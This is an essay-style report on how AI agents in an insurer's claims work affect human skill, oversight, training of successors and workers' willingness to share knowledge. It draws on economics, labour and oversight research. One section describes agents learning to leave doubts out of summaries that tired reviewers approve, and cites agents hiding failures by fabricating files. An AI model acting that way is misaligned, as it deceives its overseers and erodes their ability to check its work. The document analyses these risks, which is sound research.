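Shen and Tamkin tested debugging, code reading and the grasp of concepts in the same people, but they measured what people had just learned, not how fast each ability fades, so any ranking of which fades first is tentative. Situation awareness, or knowing what is going on at the moment, probably fades first because it depends on being involved in the work. If the agents failed, even an assessor in perfect practice wouldn't know which claims were half settled. Attention also fades quickly, within about half an hour according to Bainbridge, but it should come back once the assessor has a reason to look.

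Recall fades more slowly, at a rate that depends on how often people use the knowledge. The colonoscopy studies give conflicting results on whether pattern recognition fades, meaning the ability to spot a polyp or a suspicious claim at a glance. Procedures are the easiest to recover because people can look them up. But Bainbridge notes that written procedures can't cover every possibility and that companies expect operators to fill the gaps. People serving as a fallback therefore most need judgment about unusual cases, which they get the fewest chances to practise.

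People are poor at noticing these changes in themselves. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available, then alone again. They did worse once the AI was gone than they had with it. In the last round, those who had asked for its help solved 3.42 items a minute and the rest solved 3.86, but people chose whether to ask, so the help may not have caused the difference. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, the students who learned more with AI didn't rate their own knowledge any higher, so people can also fail to notice that they have improved.

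Employers can also fail to notice when people lose their judgment. Fan describes an online learning platform where, after ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on problems that AI could solve. Their scores fell on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones. An insurer that looks only at what its assessors and AI agents produce together could likewise miss a decline in the assessors' own judgment.

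The assessors may keep their bargaining power for some time after losing their skill, because their threat to leave works as long as the company believes it couldn't get through an outage without them. The first long outage would reveal that they can't do the work either.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi go further than Bainbridge and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising AI agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. An agent produces plans and actions faster than anyone can read them, and it repeatedly prompts for permission. The supervisor gets tired of approving and starts to take shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who take such shortcuts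 stop weighing evidence and gradually get worse at it.

They answer the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. A search engine returns documents for the user to judge, but an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, which means following a many-step plan as it unfolds. They add that reports of difficulty are accumulating and that agents are improving too fast for people to adapt to any one version.

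The claim combines two effects with very different support. Bainbridge was drawing on research that was already decades old when she wrote that people can't keep their attention on a system for long when little is happening, and repeated requests for approval plausibly make this worse. But much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite for a lasting decline comes from people using AI for their own work, such as writing essays, and some of it is self-reported. A better test would follow the same overseers for a year and test them without AI.

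*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a more relevant study, in which people checked claims. They were more accurate while they had AI help. Over several weeks, however, they got no better at judging claims before receiving help, and their accuracy on new claims just after using the AI declined. This suggests that AI help may weaken people's ability to check claims, but it is only one result. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* concludes that people are often more capable when working with AI and may be less capable when it is taken away. It adds that there is little field evidence for this loss, and that research on earlier technologies mostly points the other way.

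Experienced assessors who still settle some claims will therefore probably keep most of their skill for a good while. Those who only approve the AI's decisions are likely to stop paying attention within the first day, and may later lose their skill too. Once their attention lapses, the insurer no longer has a reliable check on the AI, even if the same assessors could still settle claims well when it fails.

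### When weak review becomes training data

Careless review can also change the agents. Mitchell and colleagues describe a potential feedback loop that starts when a company treats its overseers' approval as a sign that an agent did well and trains the agent to get more of it.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 10% of the payments the insurer's agents propose are bad. The agents can write a candid summary that lists the doubts about a claim or a smooth one that leaves them out. Assessors approve every good payment. Alert assessors catch 80% of the bad ones with either summary, while tired assessors catch 60% with the candid summary and 20% with the smooth one.

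| | Proposals approved | Bad payments, as a share of all proposals |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert, either summary** | 92% | 2% |
| **Tired, candid summary** | 94% | 4% |
| **Tired, smooth summary** | 98% | 8% |

While the assessors are alert, the agents gain nothing by leaving doubts out of their summaries. Once the assessors are tired, they approve summaries without doubts more often, so training on approvals will favour those summaries. Bad payments then rise from 4% to 8%. Approvals rise too, so the company may conclude that its agents have improved. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the missing doubts make it even harder for the assessors to notice what they are overlooking.

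An agent that can predict where its overseer won't look might also learn to leave its failures there. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures by fabricating files or substituting other sources when they couldn't get the right ones.

They present the loop as a risk and don't show it happening in a working system. The loop also depends on human approval being used in training. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers increasingly use feedback from AI instead, which would weaken the loop but would also remove one way people correct the agents. The insurer could break the loop by training on what investigators find in randomly chosen claims, as long as the investigators do the work themselves and don't start from the agents' summaries.

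### Unwritten and unused

An assessor who leaves a rule out of the manual makes it harder for the agents to learn, but that doesn't help her remember it. If she stops using the rule, she may be unable to recall it when she needs it, and with no written copy to check, the company would have lost the rule.

Unwritten judgment is the most likely to fade from disuse, because it exists only in the people who exercise it. Practised skill also depends on use, but not on secrecy. Withheld information lasts longer if somebody writes it down privately. A list of dishonest garages in a locked drawer won't fade from disuse, though it will go out of date as garages close or change hands.

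Using private knowledge helps people remember it but can also reveal it to the AI. An assessor who applies her private rule to real claims every day will remember it, and each decision goes into the files the AI agents learn from. If she saves the rule for emergencies, it stays secret but she gets no practice. She could practise on claims whose results never reach the agents, though the company would have to set aside time for that, and she could do the same exercises with a rule that was in the manual.

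## Who will hold the knowledge in the next generation?

The twelve assessors will all retire, however well they keep in practice, so the reserve lasts only if younger people learn from them. If an assessor's career lasts 24 years, the insurer needs one new assessor every two years, compared with about 21 a year when it employed 500. Even that one may be hard to train, because the company used to get its experts almost as a by-product of settling claims. Juniors did the simple claims near people who did the hard ones, and some of the juniors became good.

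### How trainees paid for their training

Polanyi wrote that an art nobody can specify in detail can be passed on "only by example from master to apprentice". Enrique Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, explains the economics of this arrangement. A junior worker gets a wage and an education, and the education is hard to buy separately. Because the knowledge is tacit, no contract can specify what she should learn and no court can check whether she learned it. Banks won't lend against the knowledge because they can't repossess it. She therefore pays for her education by doing routine work for less than she could earn elsewhere.

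This may help explain why junior investment bankers put up with weeks of 100 hours or more, and why fewer than 1% of applicants get into the internship programmes at JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs. Some may just want the name on their CV, but there is also evidence that people learn from being near experts. In a study by Emanuel and colleagues that Ide cites, younger engineers at a large American firm got more feedback when they worked in the same place as experienced colleagues, and later wrote better code.

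When AI takes over routine work, companies can start to lose money on training. Suppose, using invented figures, that a trainee at the insurer settles simple claims that would otherwise cost the company $50,000 a year. She earns $40,000 and takes up $10,000 of an assessor's time, so training her costs the company nothing overall. Then AI agents learn to settle the same claims for $2,000. Even if she worked for free, she would now cost the company $8,000 a year more than her work is worth. The training might raise her later earnings by much more than that, but she has no savings to pay for it and can't borrow. The company could pay, but she might take what she learned to a competitor.

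### Ide's model

In Ide's model, people are novices for one period and experts for the next. An expert runs a project made up of N routine tasks. Machines can do I of them, and novices do the rest, so each expert hires N − I novices, which Ide assumes is more than one. An expert with skill q produces

q · m^I · h^(N − I),

where m is a machine's productivity in a task and h is a novice's, with m greater than h. Each novice picks up everything her expert knows and has the same skill in the next period.

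Each working expert trains more than one successor, so there are only enough novices for the more skilled experts. The least skilled drop out, and the best experts' methods spread. In the long run, output grows by a factor of (N − I)^θ per generation. The exponent θ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when exceptional skill is more common.

The experts decide what to automate. In the model they hand over every task a machine can do, and would do so even if novices worked for nothing, because the machine does the task better. If machines become able to do a further Δ tasks, output after s generations, relative to what it would have been, is

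(m/h)^Δ · (1 − Δ/(N − I))^(−(1 − θ)) · (1 − Δ/(N − I))^(θs).

The first factor is the gain from using better machines. The second is the gain from novices whom the top experts no longer need. These novices go to less skilled experts, who can now run projects of their own. The third is a loss that grows over time, because these novices learn from worse mentors and become worse mentors themselves.

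Ide illustrates this with N = 2.7, I = 1, θ = 0.5, machines twice as productive as novices, and Δ = 0.5. Growth per generation falls from about 30% to about 10%, with these effects on output:

| Generations after automation | Output compared with no automation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 68% higher |
| 1 | 41% higher |
| 2 | 19% higher |
| 3 | About the same |
| 4 | 16% lower |

Nobody loses a job in this example. Every novice still works beside an expert, so employment figures alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

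Experts who replace novices with machines ignore part of the resulting loss because they can't charge novices the full value of their teaching. Training under a leading expert may be worth far more to a novice than the wage she gives up. If she could pay the full value, the expert would lose that payment by replacing her, and might keep her on. But her wage can't fall below zero, so she can offer only her labour, which the machine has made less valuable. Ide shows that automation then lowers total welfare if society gives enough weight to later generations.

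An earlier version of the paper roughly estimated the effect for the United States, starting in 2035. If entry-level work shrank permanently by 5%, output would be 0.7% higher at first, but the gain would disappear by 2050, and by 2100 output would be 2.7% lower than without AI. If it shrank by 30%, an initial gain of 7% would disappear by 2055, and output would be 14% lower by 2100. These losses amount to 0.05 and 0.35 percentage points of annual growth. If junior jobs came back after 20 years, the lasting loss would be under 0.4% in either case. The June 2026 version uses a different model and drops these estimates from its main text, so they are best read as illustrations.

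The opposite can also happen. If automation lets the best experts supervise many more projects, they may train more novices in total. Technology that creates new work for juniors also speeds up growth. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI is more consistent with it displacing junior work than creating it.

The model also assumes that machines do only the routine part, which is already doubtful for the AI agents of 2026. If AI improves faster than people would have passed on their skills, output may not suffer. The insurer would still run out of people who can check the agents or stand in for them, so growth is a poor measure of what the reserve is meant to protect.

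### Poorer data and less shared knowledge

Cai (2026), in *The AI Skill Trap*, considers workers who keep their jobs and choose how much of each task to hand to AI. Doing the work builds skill faster than delegating it. A beginner gains the most from AI's help, so she delegates the most, learns the least and needs just as much help the next year. Workers who start above a certain skill level do enough of the work themselves to become experts, while the rest never become experts because their careers are too short for the effort to be worthwhile.

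The AI in this model learns from records of what workers did. When a worker delegates a task, the record mostly repeats what the AI had already learned, while doing it herself may add something new. The harm from poorer records doesn't fall on any single worker, so together workers delegate too much. Cai fits the model to data on wages and job turnover from before AI. If every newcomer starts at the lowest skill level, workers delegate 88% of their work on average, whereas a planner who took the records into account would have them delegate 39%. Average skill would then be about 29% higher and the AI's data 51% better.

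The planner would raise welfare by about 12% in the long run, but by only 0.3% after counting the years people spend rebuilding their skills. Some beginners would stay dependent on AI even then. More efficient AI wouldn't solve the problem either. If it became 20 times as efficient at processing data, workers would delegate 99% of their work and leave it very little new data.

This is a good argument for keeping people in practice, but it counts against secrecy, since skilled work improves the AI only if someone records it. Cai also accepts that the problem is smaller where people can verify results no matter who did the work. The insurer's random investigations would still supply fresh data, as long as the insurer kept training investigators.

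Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, reach a bleaker conclusion about knowledge that a whole community shares. In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how burglaries usually happen, and knowledge of the case at hand. A person who works through a case learns some of both, and other people can use the general part. An AI agent that gives accurate advice on each case removes much of the reason to do that work. General knowledge then goes out of date faster than people renew it. Once it falls below a certain level, learning is no longer worth the effort, and general knowledge eventually vanishes. Even accurate advice about a particular case is then useless.

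Acemoglu and colleagues call this knowledge collapse. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* had already used the term for a loss of human understanding caused instead by widespread reliance on recursive AI systems, whose output tends towards the centre of what is already known.

Collective knowledge collapses completely only under strong assumptions. Some survives if AI produces general knowledge of its own, which the mathematical proofs of 2026 show it can do. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), the Stone Center's summary of the paper, adds that knowledge erodes but doesn't disappear in professions with mandatory training. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the paper's model has no overlapping generations, and so no older people who stay on to teach.

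Some evidence suggests that people are already sharing less knowledge with one another. Cai cites a finding that weekly contributions to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by 25% after ChatGPT came out, though many of the missing posts may have been easy questions that added little. Bisht and colleagues cite a study of 41 million research papers in which AI adoption was associated with 22% less engagement between scientists.

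Acemoglu and colleagues propose limiting the accuracy of AI advice, which would be hard to defend to a patient or a claimant. They also find that pooling what people learn always helps, but twelve assessors who share a rule only with one another are barely pooling it.

### Surgeons and payrolls

The best-known field study of trainees losing their part in the work is *Shadow Learning* (2018), for which Matt Beane compared robotic with traditional surgery at five sites over two years. He also interviewed people about surgical training at 13 leading American teaching hospitals. In traditional open surgery, trainees learned by gradually taking on more of the work. In robotic surgery they had a much smaller part, and the approved way of training failed them. Some turned to unapproved ways of learning, the "shadow learning" of the title. UC Santa Barbara, Beane's university at the time, quotes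 his estimate that residents get "ten to twenty times less practice".

Senior surgeons still had to operate these robots, but they needed less help, and trainees lost most of their practice as a result. An AI system could therefore stop experts from training their successors long before it can do the experts' job.

In office work, employers may be hiring fewer juniors. Using American records from the payroll company ADP, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers held steady. In a 2026 revision with data to June of that year, they found that employment of young workers in exposed occupations was 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. The gap had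 widened steadily since August 2025, but they found no widespread job loss across the economy.

The 19% gap is relative to less exposed peers, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these young people lost their jobs. If their peers' employment grew by 10%, for example, their own would have fallen by about 11%.

Economists disagree about how much of this AI has caused. In the 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the decline concentrated in occupations where AI automates work instead of assisting with it. The decline remained when they excluded technology firms and when they controlled for shocks to individual companies, so a slump in the technology industry can't be the whole explanation. Ide also cites Hosseini and Lichtinger, who found that firms adopting generative AI cut junior employment by 9% relative to other firms but did not cut senior employment.

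Ide lists a contrary study by Johnston and Makridis that found gains in jobs and pay for younger workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute that finding to data that may be too coarse. Humlum and Vestergaard found widespread use of chatbots in Denmark but little measurable effect on earnings. In Brazil, AI seems to have displaced young people from administrative jobs while helping those in production.

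AI is probably responsible for part of the American gap. But nobody assigned it to occupations at random, so something else that affected the same junior jobs could explain the rest. The payroll data also don't show who trains the young people who do find work, which is what matters in Ide's model. His only evidence on that is news reports of graduates going to smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them.

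Even if the cause were clear, the damage would show up late. Someone who fails to get a first job at 22 in 2026 might have become an expert in the late 2030s. An insurer with twelve good assessors could stop training people today and notice nothing wrong for ten years.

### Could machines train people faster?

Apprenticeship is slow, and much of the work teaches a trainee little. Suppose one insurance claim in 10,000 involves a particular kind of fraud. A trainee who settles 48 claims a day will see it about once every 208 working days, and may not find out whether she got it right. A simulator could show her twenty examples in an afternoon and give her feedback on each one.

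Some evidence supports this optimism. In the call-centre study, new workers with an AI assistant soon matched more experienced colleagues without one. In the school trial, the chatbot that gave hints raised practice scores without measurably harming exam scores. Surgical training has adapted too. IEEE Spectrum's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022) describes a virtual-reality system that lets trainees practise procedures anywhere. At CU Anschutz, a medical campus in Colorado, surgical residents who had already assisted at the bedside now practise at the robot's console, and one said this made her feel more prepared.

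Feeling prepared doesn't guarantee operating well, though. The call-centre workers still had the assistant when the researchers compared them, so that comparison doesn't show what they could do without it. None of this evidence compares a simulator with an apprenticeship of the same length or cost.

In the earlier version of his paper, Ide argues that AI's effect on learning depends largely on whether people can follow its reasoning. If they can't, a novice who watches an expert use the system learns only to consult it. If they can, she learns the knowledge behind its answers, and AI no longer discourages hands-on learning. Simulators and tutors can probably replace a lot of apprenticeship where someone already knows the right answer. They will be less useful for learning to assess a new kind of flood damage or to decide how much doubt to tolerate before refusing a claim.

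### Teaching the trainee and the machine

An AI tutor can teach the assessors' private rules only if someone gives it those rules, and then they are no longer reserved.

Recording lessons for human trainees causes the same difficulty. IEEE Spectrum describes one of Beane's remedies for the shortage of surgical practice as a shared library of surgical videos that surgeons annotate. But SciTechDaily reports that researchers at Johns Hopkins and Stanford trained a surgical robot on videos of operations, and that it performed procedures as proficiently as human surgeons. A library that taught residents well would probably also be good training data for surgical robots.

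How much this matters depends on what the insurer wants to preserve. It can teach practised skill openly, since a fallback doesn't need to be secret. Withheld information hardly needs teaching, because an assessor can pass on her list of dishonest garages in a minute without leaving a trace in the company's systems.

Unwritten judgment is much harder to pass on secretly. A trainee has to see many real claims and ask why the assessor doubted some and not others. To answer, the assessor has to put some of her judgment into words. She might say that burglary victims rarely remember what everything cost. If she states this rule on a recorded video call or in the company's chat system, the agents may be able to learn it. Her corrections reveal even more, because when she overrules a trainee's decision in the claims system, she creates a record of the case, the wrong answer and the right one, which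 is ideal training data.

The assessors could teach in person and off the record, using old claims on paper. This might work for one recruit every two years, but it gives up tools that could speed up training, and the company couldn't see what the recruit is learning. It also spreads knowledge slowly. In Ide's model, long-run growth stops if each expert trains only one successor, because the best methods no longer reach more people in each generation.

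An assessor also has less reason to teach than she used to. Trainees once handled the simple claims for her, but the agents do that now. And if her private rules make her hard to replace, teaching them to others makes her job less secure.

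## What happens when workers withhold what they know?

An assessor who won't teach her rules to trainees or put them in the manual is using a tactic much older than AI. The French sociologist Michel Crozier described it in *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964), which draws on his study of France's state tobacco factories. Written rules and seniority determined almost everything there, including who did which job. But the rules couldn't control when machines broke down, and only the maintenance workers knew how to repair them.

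They took care to keep it that way. They explained nothing to the machine operators, made the blueprints and repair instructions disappear from the plants, and adjusted each machine to settings that only they knew. Supervisors could not judge their work. The operators resented them but depended on them, because a stoppage meant working harder afterwards to catch up.

Crozier concluded that power goes to whoever controls something the others need and can't predict. He also thought experts tend to lose this power through their own success, because an organisation can do without them once their methods become rules. The maintenance workers kept their power by making sure nobody wrote their methods down.

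### From the stopwatch to the screen recorder

Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer, had set out to end this kind of dependence half a century earlier. As Sarah O'Connor recounts in *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (The Straits Times, 2026), Taylor believed factory workers had a "mass of rule-of-thumb or traditional knowledge" which they passed on by word of mouth, and he sent managers with stopwatches and notebooks to record it. He also knew that workers hid how fast they could work because employers who found out tended to cut the rate they paid for each piece.

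Harry Braverman attacked Taylor's programme in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), arguing that it separated planning a job from doing it so that managers could use their monopoly of knowledge to control each step. Later critics objected that Braverman had made workers look too passive. The tobacco factories support that objection, because maintenance workers there continued to plan their work as well as do it for decades after Taylor.

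According to *Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026), Meta installed software on employees' computers in April 2026 to record their mouse movements, keystrokes and screens as training data for AI. Meta was cutting about 10% of its workforce at the time, and many employees believed they were training their replacements. More than 1,600 signed a petition asking Meta to cancel the programme or make it optional, and Meta had scaled it back by June.

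Even if the recording stopped, people would still pass on their knowledge to an AI assistant by using it. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) follows a single correction through a customer-support system. A worker replaces the assistant's unsuitable reply with one that offers an approved exception to a customer in hardship. The system logs both replies, and a quality team turns the better one into a model answer. Developers can then use the pair to train an add-on to the AI model and build it into the next assistant. The company would then keep a version of the worker's judgment even if she left.

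The tobacco workers could repair a machine without teaching anyone how, but an assessor who corrects the insurer's AI agents can't avoid teaching them. If she stops using the agents altogether, she may be unable to do her job.

### Do people hold back when they find out?

*Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) reports an experiment on this with 1,039 full-time American workers. More than 80% said they knew more about areas such as dealing with clients than their employer's documents covered. Everyone watched a two-minute video about what AI can do at work. One version also explained that AI systems learn these tasks from records of people doing them.

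Workers who saw that version were more reluctant to share what they knew. On an index of five measures, such as refusing to document their work in detail or to hand over their personal AI prompts, withholding was 35% higher than in the other group. Only one of the five differences was statistically significant on its own at the 5% level. The answers also describe what people think they would do, and a worker may find it harder to refuse her manager than to say on a survey that she would.

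The 2025 draft included a test with something at stake for the participants, who earned money by answering surveys. Cullen and colleagues asked whether participants would let an AI company use their answers to build an artificial survey-taker. Nearly everyone agreed, and the video lowered agreement by only about 3%. Participants who had seen the video asked for $13 more to take a long follow-up survey that would train such a system, but this difference could easily have been due to chance.

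A version from March 2026 found a much larger effect. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* reports that the new experiment offered 971 participants a $10 bonus for their past survey data. Of those who learned that AI could train on such records, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the others. The informed group was also less willing to take future surveys at their existing pay. The effect may have been larger partly because the new video mentioned survey answers specifically.

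So people will give up some money to keep their records out of AI training, but refusing $10 from a researcher is easier than refusing an employer, and survey answers aren't professional expertise. Gans and Landry cite another result from the 2026 version, that 91% of workers could name at least one way to limit what their employer records. The most common were talking off the record and writing less detailed documents. This shows that workers think they could withhold knowledge, but it is little evidence of how many do.

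In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 61 people in human resources, marketing, sales and management work through a realistic problem, such as a private complaint about a manager. A language model then extracted reusable advice from each person's answer, reasoning and conversations with simulated coworkers. When the advice was for human professionals, 30 of 31 people allowed its reuse, compared with 23 of 30 when it was for AI systems.

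The difference is statistically significant, but the sample was small and the study didn't involve participants' own employers. Participants were warier of AI and expected to lose more influence and control by sharing knowledge with it, yet about three-quarters still shared. Any plan to keep a rule from AI by common agreement has to account for that majority.

Commercial polls give more dramatic figures. *Anställda saboterar företagets AI* (Colliander, 2026) reports a poll by Writer, an AI company, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence. In it, 29% of employees, and 44% of the youngest group, said they deliberately undermined their company's AI strategy. The poll is weak evidence that workers hide knowledge, because Writer has a commercial interest in the subject and undermining a strategy could mean many other things.

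### How withholding can hurt both sides

Cullen and colleagues also modeled why a sensible worker would hold back knowledge. In the first of two periods, the company hires workers, and each decides how much of her knowledge to use on the job, where the company can record it. The company trains an AI system on the records. In the second period, it bargains with the workers again, but now it can get some of the work done without them.

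Suppose a worker's full knowledge is worth θ to the company in each period, and the AI can produce α without her. If her bargaining power entitles her to a share γ of whatever she adds, her wage in the second period is

γ · (θ − α),

or zero if the AI produces more than she does. The better she teaches the AI in the first period, the larger α becomes and the less she earns in the second.

An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. An assessor's work is worth 10 in each of two periods, and she and the insurer split the gains equally. An AI trained on everything she does could produce work worth 6. The table shows each side's total earnings over both periods.

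| | Assessor | Company |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| **AI learns from her and she doesn't know** | 5 + 2 = 7 | 5 + 8 = 13 |
| **She knows, and hides everything** | 0 + 5 = 5 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

In the second row, the AI produces nothing she couldn't have produced herself. It only lets the company pay her less, because the two sides now split 4 instead of 10. In the third row, hiding costs her nothing, and she hides everything. The company can't write a contract that requires her to reveal knowledge it doesn't know she has, and once her first wage is settled, she gains by keeping her knowledge from the AI. The company foresees that she will produce nothing in the first period, so it pays her nothing then. Both sides would do better if the company could credibly promise never to train on her records.

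The third row is extreme because the model treats revealing knowledge and doing the work as the same thing. Gans and Landry point out that the methods workers most often mention, such as talking off the record, need not lower their output. If the assessor could do all her work and still teach the AI nothing, both sides would earn 10, as if the AI did not exist. The loss would then be whatever the AI could have added, which is zero in this example but could be large for an insurer whose agents settle 10,000 claims a day.

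Groups also find it hard to keep withholding knowledge. In the model, when one worker reveals more, the others have less reason to hold back, because the AI has already learned much of what they were protecting. If all twelve assessors know a rule and each independently has a 95% chance of keeping it from the agents, the chance that it stays secret is 0.95¹², or about 54%.

### Earning more by training a replacement

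Gans and Landry reach a more optimistic conclusion about wages. In their model, a company has to make a job worth keeping, or the worker will idle until someone catches her. The AI learns from the worker only when she makes an effort, and her job ends once it has learned enough. Because she can delay that by idling, the company has to pay her more to keep her working.

Say that effort costs her c a year, the company catches idlers at a rate of λ a year, and training finishes at a rate of μ a year. On these assumptions, the job has to be worth

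c / (λ − μ)

more to her than unemployment. If effort costs $10,000 a year and the company takes a year on average to catch an idler, this comes to $10,000 without AI. If the AI will take an average of two years to learn her job, it rises to $20,000. She is better off than before, even though she is training her replacement.

She can also obstruct the AI by working normally but hiding the context it needs, for example by dealing with customers on channels that nobody records. In the model, she will do this if the AI would finish learning sooner, on average, than the company would catch her. The company prevents this by training the AI more slowly, so nobody in the model obstructs, but the possibility still limits how fast the company can automate.

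The two models differ mainly in when the company sets pay. Gans and Landry suggest that both could apply to the same workplace, with wages rising while the AI learns and falling afterwards for those who stay. They also describe a remedy, a bonus paid when training is complete. In the example, a $10,000 bonus would remove both the extra pay and the worker's reason to obstruct. But the company would gain by denying that her cooperation had completed the system, so she may not believe its promise to pay the bonus.

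### Why selling records one at a time can backfire

If workers hide knowledge because the company takes it without paying, one answer is to let each worker sell it. In the 2025 experiment, about 70% of the workers who had seen the video about training data liked this idea, more than supported either collective ownership or a ban on using work records for AI. In the model, letting workers sell their knowledge stops them from hiding it, but it can also leave them with almost nothing.

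Suppose two assessors know the same rules, and either one's records would be enough to train an AI worth 8 to the insurer. If the insurer already expects to have one assessor's records, the other's add nothing (8 − 8 = 0), so neither assessor can get more than a token price. If they bargain together and refuse, the insurer has no records and gets none of the 8. With equal bargaining power, the assessors get 4 between them and the insurer keeps 4. They would get all 8 only if the insurer had no bargaining power.

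Selling separately can also lower workers' wages. In the earlier example, the AI could produce 6 and the assessor 10. Suppose three identical assessors each own their records. Even if one withdraws hers, the insurer can train the same AI on the records of the other two. Her wage in the second period is then still half of 10 − 6, or 2, instead of the 5 she would have earned without AI. Each sale hurts the other sellers, but no seller takes that into account. Even a worker with all the bargaining power would get only 4 instead of 10.

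Workers have the least bargaining power when their data are perfect substitutes for one another. An assessor who alone understands marine insurance could sell her records for a good price. But most companies train AI on many people who do similar work, and the experiment suggests that workers know this lowers the price they can ask. The video led participants to ask for $13 more, but only $4 more when Cullen and colleagues reminded them that the researchers could use someone else's data. Neither figure is statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence.

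In the model, collective ownership solves the problem because a refusal removes everyone's records at once. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge leaving out conflict inside the union, where the best assessor may object to an equal split. It is also unclear what legal claim workers would have to records they made on company time with company equipment.

Individual and collective ownership both assume that the company can remove a worker's records if talks fail. Ekelhart and colleagues explain that this is feasible for a document with a known author, but much harder once training has spread the document's influence through a model's weights. Current methods for removing that influence can damage the model's other abilities and are hard to verify. Workers therefore have to reach an agreement before the company trains on the records.

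Some unions have bargained over AI without having to hide how their members work. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes the Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement, under which studios cannot use AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay and cannot make writers use AI. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA won rules on consent and payment for digital replicas. Both unions could bargain because the studios needed their members. Whether a whole society can rely on being needed is still an open question.

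Legislators could also act without waiting for a union. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) includes intellectual property protection for workers' expertise among nine policies to consider. If each worker held and sold that property alone, workers would face the same problem as the two assessors. Ajunwa's *AI and Captured Capital* (2025) proposes making firms that automate with workers' data pay into a fund for a guaranteed income. This would avoid the problem because the amount paid would not depend on what any one worker could negotiate.

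### Colleague Skill and the reply to it

In the spring of 2026, Chinese office workers began joking about "distilling" one another. The joke started with Colleague Skill (also written colleague.skill), a free program that turns a coworker's messages and documents into a "skill", a set of instructions that an AI agent can follow. Jiang, in *Colleague Skill*, identifies its developer as Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old engineer at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, who told a Chinese newspaper that he built it on a whim in under four hours. In his description of the program, Zhou suggested using it when "your colleague quit, leaving behind a mountain of unmaintained docs", and promised the departed colleague "cyber-immortality".

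The *colleague-skill* project was a real program, although Caiwei Chen's report for MIT Technology Review, *Chinese tech workers are starting to train their AI doubles*, calls it a spoof. Its page explains how to install it and recommends tools for exporting chat histories from WeChat, China's main messaging app. A later version of the page, by titanwings (2026), renames the project Distilly and extends it to former partners and celebrities.

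A protest followed on 3 April, when a blogger announced an "anti-distillation" skill, according to ForkLog. ForkLog presents it as a way to protect workers from having their knowledge copied. AI Insight Log's *When a Colleague Is Cloned into an AI* explains that the tool removes personal expertise from a skill file made from someone's work. The worker can then hand over the file without its valuable parts.

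A separate project, *Anti Colleague-Skill*, offers arguments to use against people who promote the original. It claims that the most valuable tacit knowledge never appears in chat logs, and warns that collecting a colleague's messages without consent may break privacy law. The first claim is too strong, given what the call-centre assistant learned from chats.

The effect on people's jobs is harder to establish. Several tech workers told Chen that their bosses were encouraging them to document their work so that AI agents could take over specific tasks. ForkLog mentions reports of employers who demanded such documents and then dismissed the people who wrote them, but it names no company. These accounts make the fear reasonable, but they don't show that any company replaced a worker with Colleague Skill or that the anti-distillation tool saved a job.

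The tool would give an assessor limited protection, because it can strip a file she hands over but not the claims, emails and corrections already on the company's servers. It would be most likely to harm colleagues who open the stripped file after she has gone and assume it is complete.

### What it costs colleagues

In 2012, Catherine Connelly and colleagues defined "knowledge hiding" as deliberately concealing knowledge that another person has asked for. Psychologists who study it usually use the term in this sense, which is narrower than leaving a rule out of a manual. People may play dumb, promise an answer and never give it, or explain that they aren't allowed to tell.

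Workers who hide knowledge often harm themselves. Matej Černe and colleagues (2014) studied 240 employees and then ran an experiment with students. They found that people who hid knowledge from coworkers became less creative, because the coworkers stopped trusting them and hid knowledge in return. The effect was weaker where the group valued learning and cooperation over outdoing one another.

In a workplace full of AI, it is hard to hide knowledge only from machines, because junior staff increasingly learn from the assistant. An assessor might say that she would gladly tell her rules to a colleague who asked, and the professionals in the study by Song and colleagues made much the same distinction between colleagues and machines. But if the best call-centre workers had kept their methods off the record, beginners would have lost much of the assistant's help and customers would have waited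 longer.

Ekelhart and colleagues cite research linking insecurity about AI to hiding knowledge at work. If that link is causal, a company that threatens its assessors' jobs while asking them to fill in the manual will probably get a poor manual and less cooperative staff.

### Protecting the worker or checking the machine

The tobacco workers kept their repair knowledge fresh by using it all the time, so they were a good fallback while they stayed. But their secrecy made the factories more fragile, since nobody else could repair the machines if these workers left. It also didn't help anyone check their work. A supervisor who suspected a repair was taking too long had no manual to compare it with.

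The conflict between bargaining and checking is sharper for the insurer's assessors. The agents can learn an assessor's private rule from the decisions it influences, so the more useful she is as a checker, the faster she gives away the knowledge she bargains with.

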